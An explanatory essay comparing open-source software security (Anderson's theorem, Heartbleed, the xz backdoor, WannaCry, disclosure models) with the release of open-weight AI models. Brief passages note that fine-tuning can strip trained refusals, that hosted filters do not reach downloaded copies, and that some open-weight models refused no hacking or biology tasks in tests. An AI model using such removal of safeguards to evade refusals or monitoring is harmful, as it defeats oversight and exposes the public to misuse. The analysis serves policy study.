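# Open-source software versus controlled release of powerful technology: where the analogy holds and where it breaks down

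## What is being compared: open-source software, downloadable AI models and controlled release

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, run, change and share. Controlled release is any arrangement in which someone decides who gets a technology, in what form and when. Both ideas figure in the dispute over AI models that anyone can download. Defenders of such models argue that publishing source code brought software wide use, outside scrutiny and repair, and they expect openness to do the same for AI. Critics think nuclear weapons and dangerous biology are closer comparisons, because some capabilities cannot be countered with a patch and nobody can recall copies that have already been released.

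### Source code and the freedom to change it

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that other programmers can read. Another program usually translates it into instructions for the machine. A company that wants to keep its methods private ships only the translated version. Customers can run that version, but it is hard to work out what it does and harder to change it.

The free software movement grew out of an objection to that arrangement. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program's users must have: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The second and fourth require source code, which the project defines as the form developers would prefer for making changes, so deliberately scrambled code doesn't count. A program is also not free if its developer can cancel the licence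 of a user who has done nothing wrong.

The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the definition of "open source", turned much the same ideas into ten criteria for licences. The two camps disagree about philosophy, but nearly all programs that meet one definition meet the other. In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the Initiative gives a reason for each criterion. It argues that reading the source is not enough for peer review or fast improvement; people must also be able to experiment with changes and redistribute them. A licence may not exclude any person or group, because the process works best with the widest range of contributors. It also may not forbid any field of use, because the Initiative wanted businesses to join the community.

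An open-source licence is designed to rule out controlled release. Nobody vets the users or limits what they use the program for, and nobody can take it back. Software must have these properties to count as open source, but critics of downloadable AI list them as dangers.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Developers train an AI model rather than writing it line by line. They write code that defines the model's structure, then run a training process that adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights, code to run them and enough hardware can use the model without the developer knowing.

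An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people often call such models "open source" although most releases leave out the training data and the training process. The Open Source Initiative does not apply the label to AI systems released without training code and detailed information about the data. The security writer Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that even this standard is too lax, because a neural network's training data is its source code. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host.

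Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, generally on far fewer examples than the original training used. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes, and speakers of a language with little text online might train one to write in that language. Fine-tuning can also remove behaviours, including the refusal of dangerous requests.

That habit is a safeguard that developers train into the weights. Developers can also filter what goes into and comes out of the model and monitor accounts for signs of abuse, but these safeguards work only where the developer or a cooperating host runs the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on 2026 tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible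 harmful uses. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Z.ai can put filters on its own hosted service, but they don't affect a copy running on someone else's machine. Z.ai also co-wrote the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, so the problem is known among companies that release weights.

The dispute also concerns capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

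### From secrecy to download

Several arrangements fall between keeping a model secret and publishing it in full. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) puts them in order, and later writers still use its scale. One level is access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps |
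|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, sometimes not even news that the model exists | Everything |
| Gradual or staged release | Smaller or more limited versions first, the rest later | The chance to study harms between stages |
| Hosted access | A website or app that answers requests | The weights, and the power to cut users off |
| Cloud or API access | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | The weights, usage records, limits on volume |
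| Downloadable | The weights | Components such as the training data |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | No exclusive hold on any component |

The scale is useful, but it doesn't separate when a model is released, who may use it and in what form they get it. Staged release concerns timing. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and by the end anyone could download it. Vetted access, which Solaiman calls gating, limits who can use a model, and a developer can combine it with a hosted service or a download. Vetting is unreliable with downloads because an approved researcher can pass the file to someone else. Even withholding the weights temporarily takes some care. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

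The step from service to download matters most for the comparison with software. A developer that offers a model as a service can enforce rules, watch for abuse and revoke access. Shevlane named this approach "structured access", according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Once the model is downloaded, the developer loses all three powers. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. A host can also correct its model for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

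### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 officials in Washington were considering how to respond to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's products (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). On 24 July a group of companies, investors and foundations published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft's later copy of the letter adds Google, Amazon and OpenAI. *Open letters about AI development*, by the programmer Willison (2026), puts the total at 235 companies.

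The signatories write that the prevailing belief in the 1980s was that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source pioneers challenged that belief, and the software their community produced now underlies most of the internet and systems at the largest technology companies, in the US military and in federal agencies. The signatories argue that the United States faces a similar choice with AI.

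Many of the arguments for open weights are economic. Open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one, put pressure on prices, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. These benefits don't depend on the history of software, since a small firm saves money by using a free model whether or not outsiders find flaws in it.

The safety argument depends much more on the analogy. The signatories write that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen the models. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and a world that relies on a few of them has a few single points of failure. The signatories word their claims carefully ("can be", "may depend"), but they cite no study or case for the claim about software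 and don't explain why the same would hold for AI.

They concede the main difference, which is that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a ban would be the wrong response.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied accusations that the company wanted a ban to protect its business, writing that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

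Amodei argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would address neither of his main fears. The greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models for its own army and police, which it can do without publishing them. The lesser is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models' own aims will go wrong. He thinks open weights may be riskier in this second case, because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and release cannot be undone, but that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

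His disagreement with the letter is limited to its safety argument. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In his example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well.

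The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* called this position ambiguous, because Amodei praises open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The objection has some force. If every capable open-weight model failed a mandatory test and so could not be released, the rule would in effect ban the models people most want. Amodei leaves room for release by mentioning new training methods that might make open weights safer, and he wants test results to settle whether they do. Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the chips that run downloaded ones.

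Their remaining disagreement is partly about when evidence is needed. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Both accept that nobody can recall the weights, so a harm demonstrated after release comes too late to withhold that model.

### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy starts from two things that share some known features and concludes that a further feature of the first probably belongs to the second as well. Counting the similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and several have moons. Those similarities are real, but they may have little to do with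 whether a planet has life.

Philosophers have proposed stricter tests. Mary Hesse required a causal link, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. Under Paul Bartha's test, the arguer must explain the connection in the familiar case, and there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new one, with no critical difference that would prevent it. For the July letter, this means explaining what made open software secure, if it was, and checking whether the same thing happens when a company publishes a model's weights.

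Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion being drawn. Missing training data may matter a great deal to the claim that outsiders will find a model's flaws, but hardly at all to the claim that startups will save money. The same test applies to critics who compare AI to nuclear weapons. They have to explain what made control of nuclear weapons work and show that AI has a counterpart, because the fact that both are dangerous shows little by itself.

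Hesse's condition is arguably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between these properties and the attraction to metal points, but he correctly predicted that points would attract lightning too. However, he offered his list as a reason to run an experiment. An analogy without a known mechanism can justify a trial, especially one that can be stopped, but the release of model weights cannot be stopped once it has happened.

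Six mechanisms need testing. The first is inspection, or whether outsiders can find faults by examining what was published. The second is repair, or whether anyone can fix a fault once it is found, and whether the fix reaches the copies in use. The third is the gap between knowledge and use, meaning how much skill, material or money someone who has the publication still needs to act on it. The fourth is modification, or what users can change, for better or worse. According to Astral Codex Ten, holders of open weights can use a frontier model but can't improve it as a frontier laboratory would. The fifth is recall, the power to withdraw a release that turns out badly. The sixth is who decides, since a single holder of the file can make the decision for everyone else.

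## Does open code become safer because more people can read it?

People who believe that outsiders make open software secure usually quote the slogan "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The programmer Eric Raymond coined it in *Release Early, Release Often*, an account of how Linus Torvalds ran the Linux operating system project in the early 1990s. Raymond's full claim is more modest: if a project has enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. Torvalds sometimes published a new version of Linux's core more than once a day. Its users ran it in different ways and had different tools, so a bug that baffled one of them might be obvious to another. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

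Raymond was mostly describing people who run a program, notice that it misbehaves and look into it. That works for bugs that users notice, but many security flaws do nothing until someone sends the program an input that no ordinary user would send. Raymond also argued that if his law were false, undiscovered bugs should have brought down a system as complex as Linux, which instead ran for months or even years without stopping. That evidence doesn't cover security flaws either, because a system can run for years and still be easy to break into.

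The slogan also leaves out some of the readers. Attackers can study the source too, and they need only one flaw.

### Anderson's theorem

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson showed that, under the standard assumptions of reliability engineering, publishing the source speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, so neither side gains more. He first presented the proof in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*.

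The argument starts with ordinary testing. Suppose a program has many bugs, and bug number i causes a failure in any given hour of random testing with a small probability Eᵢ. The chance that nobody has hit that bug after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt). If the developers fix every bug as soon as a tester hits it, the failure rate after t hours is a sum over all the bugs:

E = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt)

Each term is the rate at which one bug causes failures, multiplied by the chance that the bug is still there. A single term shrinks very fast as testing goes on. The total shrinks slowly, because a large program has bugs of every degree of rarity, and removing the common ones leaves the rare ones. In a typical large program there are about as many bugs that turn up once in 100 to 1,000 hours as bugs that turn up once in 1,000 to 10,000. With that spread the sum comes to

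E ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was at the start. To get a program that runs 10,000 hours between failures, then, someone has to test it for something like 10,000 hours. Engineers had already seen this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

The rate cannot fall more slowly than this because it only goes down as bugs are removed, so the current rate multiplied by t cannot exceed the number of bugs found so far, let alone the number at the start. In an appendix, Anderson uses an argument from statistical mechanics to show that the rate also stays near K/t over a wide range of t. The equation in the body of his paper leaves out the first Eᵢ, which the appendix includes. Without it, the sum would give the number of bugs that remain, not the failures they cause, and K/t would not follow.

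Now suppose the developers hide the source. Testers can only feed the program inputs and see what breaks, so each bug takes them λ times longer to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature systems. After t hours, they have done the equivalent of only t/λ hours of testing with the source, so the program is λ times easier to break for anyone who can read the source. But the attackers can't read it either, which makes them λ times slower. The two effects cancel, and the rate is K/t again.

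Taking K = 1, t = 10,000 hours and λ = 5 gives these results:

| Who can read the source | Effective hours of testing | Chance that an attacker finds a flaw in a given hour |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nobody | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Testers only | 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Attackers only | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

When nobody has the source, testing is less effective, so someone who could read the code would find a flaw in one hour out of 2,000. Attackers without the source are five times slower, which brings the figure back to one in 10,000. Anderson's second printed equation mixes up this case with the one where only testers have the source, though his conclusions about both are right. He doesn't work out the case where only attackers have the source, but it follows from the same formula. An example is a closed product whose source leaks after years of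 testing by people who never saw it.

A company that keeps its code secret wants the "testers only" row, which is five times better than the alternatives. Anderson thought that advantage would usually disappear. A few dozen employees with the source might test a commercial product for some months, and then tens of thousands of outsiders would test it without the source. Even if λ were 100, those outsiders would do as much testing as 200 insiders if there were 20,000 of them. Most of the testing would then have been done without the source, and the product's figure would be back near one in 10,000.

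The theorem assumes that a program has enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent, that testers and attackers find them at random, and that developers fix them at once. Anderson did not think real software met these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. Governments that sold radio spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different sums, and economists could use the theorem to work out where to look for the reasons.

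### What tips the balance

Delay is probably the most important departure from the ideal. In the IBM records, the company fixed a bug the eighth time someone reported it. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, an attacker can search the Linux source for places where it would work, but has to build test cases to try it on Windows. Openness helps the attacker until Linux's developers have made the same search and fixed what they found. Anderson suspected that such temporary effects dominated network security at the time, since most break-ins used flaws that already had a patch.

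Other departures favour open code. Programmers may take more care when strangers will read their work, which would lower K. Users of open programs may also be better testers because they know how to report a bug, while Windows users were more likely to restart the machine. Anderson supported this with a rough calculation. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported flaws a year, but Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users. If more users meant more testing, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. It wasn't, so better code or better testers must have compensated for Linux's smaller number of users.

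That inference is shaky, partly for a reason Anderson himself gave. Hostile testers find far more flaws than friendly ones, and Windows attracted more hostile testers. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. A product that attracts such people will have more reported flaws than an equally bad product that doesn't.

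Finding one flaw can also lead people to others like it, so the assumption that flaws are independent fails. The processors that protected cash-machine PINs had been in use for about twenty years, and few people outside the payment industry had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept away both attackers and the people who might have reported the problems. Defenders can also benefit when flaws are related. Once it was clear that many flaws came from programs writing past the end of the memory set aside for them, developers built tools to catch that mistake everywhere.

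Commercial vendors have reasons not to fix flaws. They gain by shipping early, and Microsoft let more serious bugs through as a release date approached. Anderson's group found that some security companies kept quiet about flaws until television coverage forced them to act. The group gave one vendor a grace period before publication, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Open projects have less to hide, though Anderson noted that paid staff are easier to organise and may do better once the excitement of a new project has gone.

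One of his examples favours attackers whether the code is open or closed. A program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. Testing turns up some bug about every thousand hours, so an attacker needs roughly that long to get in. A defender who spends a million hours will find and fix about a thousand bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is one in a thousand. Extra readers on the defending side would help this program very little unless there were a great many of them or it had fewer bugs to begin with.

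Anderson also pointed out that a component's safety depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, not the scrutiny it could get. Volunteers tend to fix the failures that irritate them. Few will study the Linux code for smartcard readers in their spare time, but a hostile government might pay people to study it.

### How long flaws survive

If many readers made code safe, flaws in widely used open programs should not last long. Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. Their study covered 7.5 years and fifteen versions, starting with the version of May 1998. They combined the project's own list of flaws with four public databases, then used the records of code changes to establish when each flaw was introduced and when it was fixed.

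Of the 140 flaws reported, 87 (62%) were already in the first version. At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first, so old code was not especially bad. Half of the old flaws that were found took more than 2.6 years to find, and the true median is higher because undiscovered flaws can't be counted.

Reports of old flaws did fall, though, from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of how reliability grows, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as Anderson's theorem predicts. They used it to estimate that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by the end of the period.

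The weak point is that nobody recorded how many people were looking for flaws or how hard they looked, so the fall in reports could mean that fewer flaws were left or that people had lost interest. OpenBSD was also a favourable case. An earlier study by Eric Rescorla had found no convincing decline for Windows NT and Solaris, which were closed at the time, or for FreeBSD, which was open.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long flaws survived in a much larger sample. They studied 5,914 flaws from eleven open projects, including Linux, the web browsers Firefox and Chromium, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. Nobody had recorded when most of these flaws were introduced, so the researchers estimated the date by averaging when the lines touched by each fix had last changed. On 1,171 flaws whose origin was known,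 the method overestimated the lifetime by 117 days on average. It can be wrong by years for a single flaw, so only the averages are informative.

The average flaw lasted 1,501 days, or about four years, between the change that introduced it and the fix. The average was about two years for Chromium and about seven for OpenSSL. Anyone could read the source of both, so something besides access must explain the gap, perhaps how much attention a project gets from paid developers or how quickly it replaces its code. The second possibility complicates the comparison, because a project that frequently rewrites its code has no very old code that could contain flaws.

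The average age of a flaw when it was repaired was also rising, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought developers were probably adding flaws about as fast as they removed them. If developers had been introducing few new flaws and working through a backlog of old ones, the proportion of young to old flaws would have shifted, and it hadn't. Anderson had similarly expected new code to cancel the gains from testing old code. Still, flawed code was younger on average than code in general, so the people looking for flaws were having some effect, and in Chromium the age difference was growing.

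Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for the effect of fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed inputs to make it fail. Open projects took it up widely from about 2016. Fuzzing is best at finding memory errors, so it should have shortened their lifetimes in Linux, but they lasted as long as other flaws and their lifetimes did not fall. Still, one fuzzing tool led to more than 3,000 fixes in Linux. Many of those bugs never received an entry in the public database of flaws, some because developers fixed them before the next release, so the study's data leave them out.

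Neither study included closed programs, because the method depends on a public record of changes. The studies show that open code can carry serious flaws for years, but not whether closed code does worse. Anderson wanted someone to study a program that had split into open and closed versions, which would be a much better test.

The measurements also stop in 2020 at the latest, before AI systems could search large bodies of code for flaws. These systems should help most with code that people haven't been reading. However, Anderson's arithmetic suggests that security will get worse first. Past testing was done at the old speed, so an attacker with a tool that finds flaws five times faster has the same odds as the attacker in the last row of the table, one chance in 2,000 each hour. That advantage lasts until defenders have used a comparable tool and fixed the flaws they found. Anyone, attacker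 or defender, can start searching open code on the day the tool appears.

### Heartbleed

The best-known counterexample to the many-eyes claim came from OpenSSL, one of the projects in the 2022 data where flaws lasted longest. Many popular web servers used OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011, its developers added a feature that let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection was still alive. The message included its own length, and OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, possibly including passwords and encryption keys.

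No ordinary user would send such a message, so normal use of the program would not reveal the flaw. Somebody had to look for it, and nobody reported it for two years after the release. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. They thought a code review would probably have caught the flaw, and noted that the project received "negligible support" even though most websites depended on it.

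Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL, asked for enough to pay half a dozen full-time developers. The project had one full-time developer, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*, and donations after the Heartbleed news came to about $9,000. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation defended Raymond's law by saying that "the eyeballs weren't really looking" (Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*). If the law holds only when people are looking, somebody has to make sure that they look, and an open-source licence doesn't do that. The Linux Foundation set up a fund for neglected projects. A writer in ACM Queue suggested that companies pay developers' invoices, and estimated that a dozen firms could fund a first-rate programmer to read one project's code full time.

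Still, Heartbleed is poor evidence that closed code is safer. It lasted about 27 months from the change that introduced it to the public fix, less than a third of the average for OpenSSL's flaws, and there is no comparable record of flaws in closed encryption software over the same years. Two teams outside the project found it, one at Google and one at the Finnish firm Codenomicon. Google fixed its own servers the day it discovered the flaw, before telling OpenSSL's developers. Customers of a closed product usually cannot make such a fix themselves.

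The two teams found the flaw within two weeks of each other, after it had gone unreported for two years. If two friendly teams could find it independently, so could a hostile one. Durumeric and colleagues searched network traffic recorded at four sites and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before it became public. This makes widespread early attacks unlikely but doesn't rule out a few careful ones elsewhere.

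### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was a mistake, but ten years later somebody used the openness of the xz project to add a flaw on purpose. Many versions of Linux include xz, a package of programs that compress files. Lasse Collin maintained it as what he called an unpaid hobby project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack from the project's public mailing list and records.

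In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, useful improvements. The next year, accounts that seem to have existed only for this purpose complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over control. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor that would let its owner run any command on certain Linux servers without logging in.

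Most of the hostile code in the xz attack was hidden in two files disguised as test data, one as a damaged archive and the other as an intact one. People don't review such files because they contain nothing a person can read. (Model weights are much harder to review for the same reason, since they consist entirely of numbers.) Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the script that activated the backdoor was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository. Someone who read the public source carefully would therefore have found only part of the attack.

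Andres Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the xz backdoor because remote logins on his test machines had become slow. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a tool that checks how programs use memory was reporting errors. He traced both problems to xz and reported the backdoor on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first compromised release. By then it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux, including test versions of Debian and Fedora.

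This is close to what Raymond originally described. One of the many people running the software had the right tools and enough curiosity, and because the code was open he could trace the slow login to its cause. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed product could have complained to the vendor, but would have found it much harder to look inside. The discovery also involved luck. Another developer had already proposed a change to a different program that would have defeated the attack by accident, and the attacker may have been hurrying to get in before that change.

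The project's openness had also let a stranger with no verified identity gain a position of trust in little more than a year. A company would at least have known whom it was hiring, although a hostile employee could do the same kind of damage with fewer outsiders able to see it. This case doesn't show which arrangement is safer. A better-written backdoor might not have slowed the logins, so we can infer little from one discovery about how many other backdoors exist in open or closed software.

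## When does publishing a flaw help the defender?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and people install it. Meanwhile, the finder has to decide whom to tell. If they publish at once, users can protect themselves, if only by switching the program off, but attackers learn about the flaw on the same day. If they tell nobody, an attacker may find it too, and users will have no defence ready.

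Security researchers usually deal with this through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the product's maker first and the public after a set time. Under the convention Anthropic describes, the finder publishes 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline pressures makers who would otherwise delay, as the vendor in Anderson's account did. The extra weeks after a patch give users time to install it.

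### Who is exposed at each step

Users are exposed from the day a flaw enters the program, but only to people who know about it. When a friendly researcher reports the flaw privately, users are no safer at first, but the maker can start on a fix. The main danger is then that somebody hostile finds the flaw before the fix is ready. The chance of that varies a great deal and is hard to measure. A second team found Heartbleed only two weeks after the first.

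Releasing a patch protects the users who install it but puts everyone else in more danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the patch repaired. Publishing the details of the flaw makes this even easier. The number of exposed users falls only as fast as people install the patch, and some never do.

Writing the patch can itself take weeks or months. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how long open projects took to deal with a flaw after its first public trace. (A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.) Across 22,700 flaws and 9,800 projects, the median was 34 days, and a flaw had a 20% chance of still being open after 150 days. More active projects took a median of 25 days and less active ones 64. The real delays are longer, because the study left out fixes that took more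 than a year and did not count the time users take to install a fix.

### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker could use the flaw to run programs on someone else's computer without a password. The US National Security Agency had already built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine. It encrypted the files it found, and the attackers demanded payment to restore them. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

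Before the patch, only the agency and whoever had obtained its tool could attack computers running an affected version of Windows. For the next 31 days, people who hadn't installed the patch were also exposed to anyone skilled enough to work out the flaw from it. After the leak, they were exposed to anyone who could download a file, and the outbreak came 28 days later. By then, owners of supported machines had had 59 days to install a free patch, but Microsoft didn't make a patch for Windows XP, an older version, available to everyone until after the outbreak began.

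People on both sides of the argument about openness can use this case. Windows is closed software, and the agency's secrecy left Windows users with a serious flaw that Microsoft could have repaired earlier had it known. But the leak did enormous damage even though a complete fix already existed. Of the six mechanisms, inspection and writing a repair had both worked by 14 March, but getting the repair to the copies in use failed.

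### Minefields and mass-market software

Soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships, while programmers learn that there is no security through obscurity. The legal scholar Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to work out when each slogan is right. He separated two effects of disclosure: how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Each can be large or small, which gives four cases:

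- **Open source:** disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, so publish.
- **Military:** disclosure helps attackers a lot and defenders little, so keep the secret.
- **Information sharing:** disclosure helps both a lot, so defenders should tell one another without telling everyone.
- **Public domain:** disclosure makes little difference to either, usually because the information is already widely available.

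Land mines are an example of the military case. Summarising Swire, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) says that an army has little to learn from outsiders about where it put its mines. The army can also identify and command its own soldiers, so it can tell them where the mines are without telling anyone else. An attacker who finds a mine by stepping on it is killed or badly injured, and so can't use the knowledge.

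Widely used software differs on all these points. An attacker can get a copy, easily attack it thousands of times in private, and use whatever works against everybody else's copy. Swire argued that a hidden defence is most valuable against a first attack and loses its value as attackers probe it. The same goes for firewalls and encryption methods, which attackers can also test repeatedly. The defenders are numerous and unknown to the maker, who cannot warn only the honest ones or order any of them to install a patch.

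Swire thought advocates of openness in software were making three assumptions: that disclosure barely helps attackers, that it leads to better designs, and that it spreads good defences to other users. Any of the three can fail, so he did not conclude that openness always suits software. Passwords and private keys should stay secret even when the program that uses them is public, because publishing them helps attackers and teaches defenders nothing. The third assumption failed in the WannaCry attack.

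Swire compared an intruder with an 11 in 12 chance of falling into a pit to a hacker who has only one copy of a program and can't risk breaking it. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that nobody who had written an attack program would make that comparison. He declined to explain the mistake, but presumably it is that a hacker can copy the program before experimenting. He also argued that analogies between physical and computer security do not work at all. People know if someone has stolen their chair, but they may never know that someone has broken into their computer.

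That difference matters, but it fits Swire's account of software better than Aitel allowed, because a hidden defence loses its value even faster if attackers can practise without anyone noticing. It also makes the model harder to use. In *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security writer Adam Shostack pointed out that a defender has to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that this is harder than Swire suggested. Defenders who guess too low will rely on a secret that attackers have already worked out.

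Swire had likened the open-source view to the theory that share prices already reflect all information, public or private, since both assume that outsiders know everything relevant. Shostack also questioned this comparison, arguing that attackers only need to know enough, and that it is hard to tell how well the underground trade in flaws works. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn. He added that if partial knowledge is enough for an attacker, there is less reason to withhold the rest.

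### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe broke Swire's two effects into smaller questions. They wanted to know whether arguments that hold for a software flaw also hold for AI research. They were writing soon after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, when several AI researchers were defending immediate publication with arguments from software security. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, argued that attackers would easily build their own, that defenders need to study the attack, and that relying on obscurity doesn't work.

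Shevlane and Dafoe begin with counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or wait for another researcher to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the last possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise everyone could publish on the grounds that someone else was about to. This is good advice for a field that can agree on a rule, but a researcher who waits alone while rivals publish adds very little security.

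For publication to help attackers, they must also come across the work, understand it, and find enough in it to act on without much extra money or skill. Defensive research can help them too. When the Grover team used its detector to filter out the fake articles the detector could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, so an attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders most when they don't already know about it. Software has many hidden flaws, so defenders usually learn something from a report of one. If a technology has a single obvious misuse, another warning adds nothing. The benefit also depends on how many more people will start working on a defence because of the publication.

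For publication to help the defender, a defence must also exist. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Detecting an attack may be enough if that stops or deters it, but some attacks overwhelm any defence, and some viruses have no vaccine. Even a good fix may be hard to spread. The owner of a website can correct it for every visitor at once, whereas physical locks have to be changed one building at a time and habits one person at a time.

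Publication matters most to people of middling ability, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". People below the zone can't use the result, and people above it could have discovered it themselves. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone includes nearly everyone who can use it. If the publication includes a finished attack program, the zone extends down to people with hardly any skill. When EternalBlue leaked, for example, the agency that built it gained nothing, but criminals who could never have built it could now use it.

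The parts of a single AI publication can help different groups of attackers. The scientific ideas help strong researchers who had nearly worked them out themselves, the code helps weaker programmers, and the weights help people who could not afford to train the model. Withholding one part therefore protects against only some attackers.

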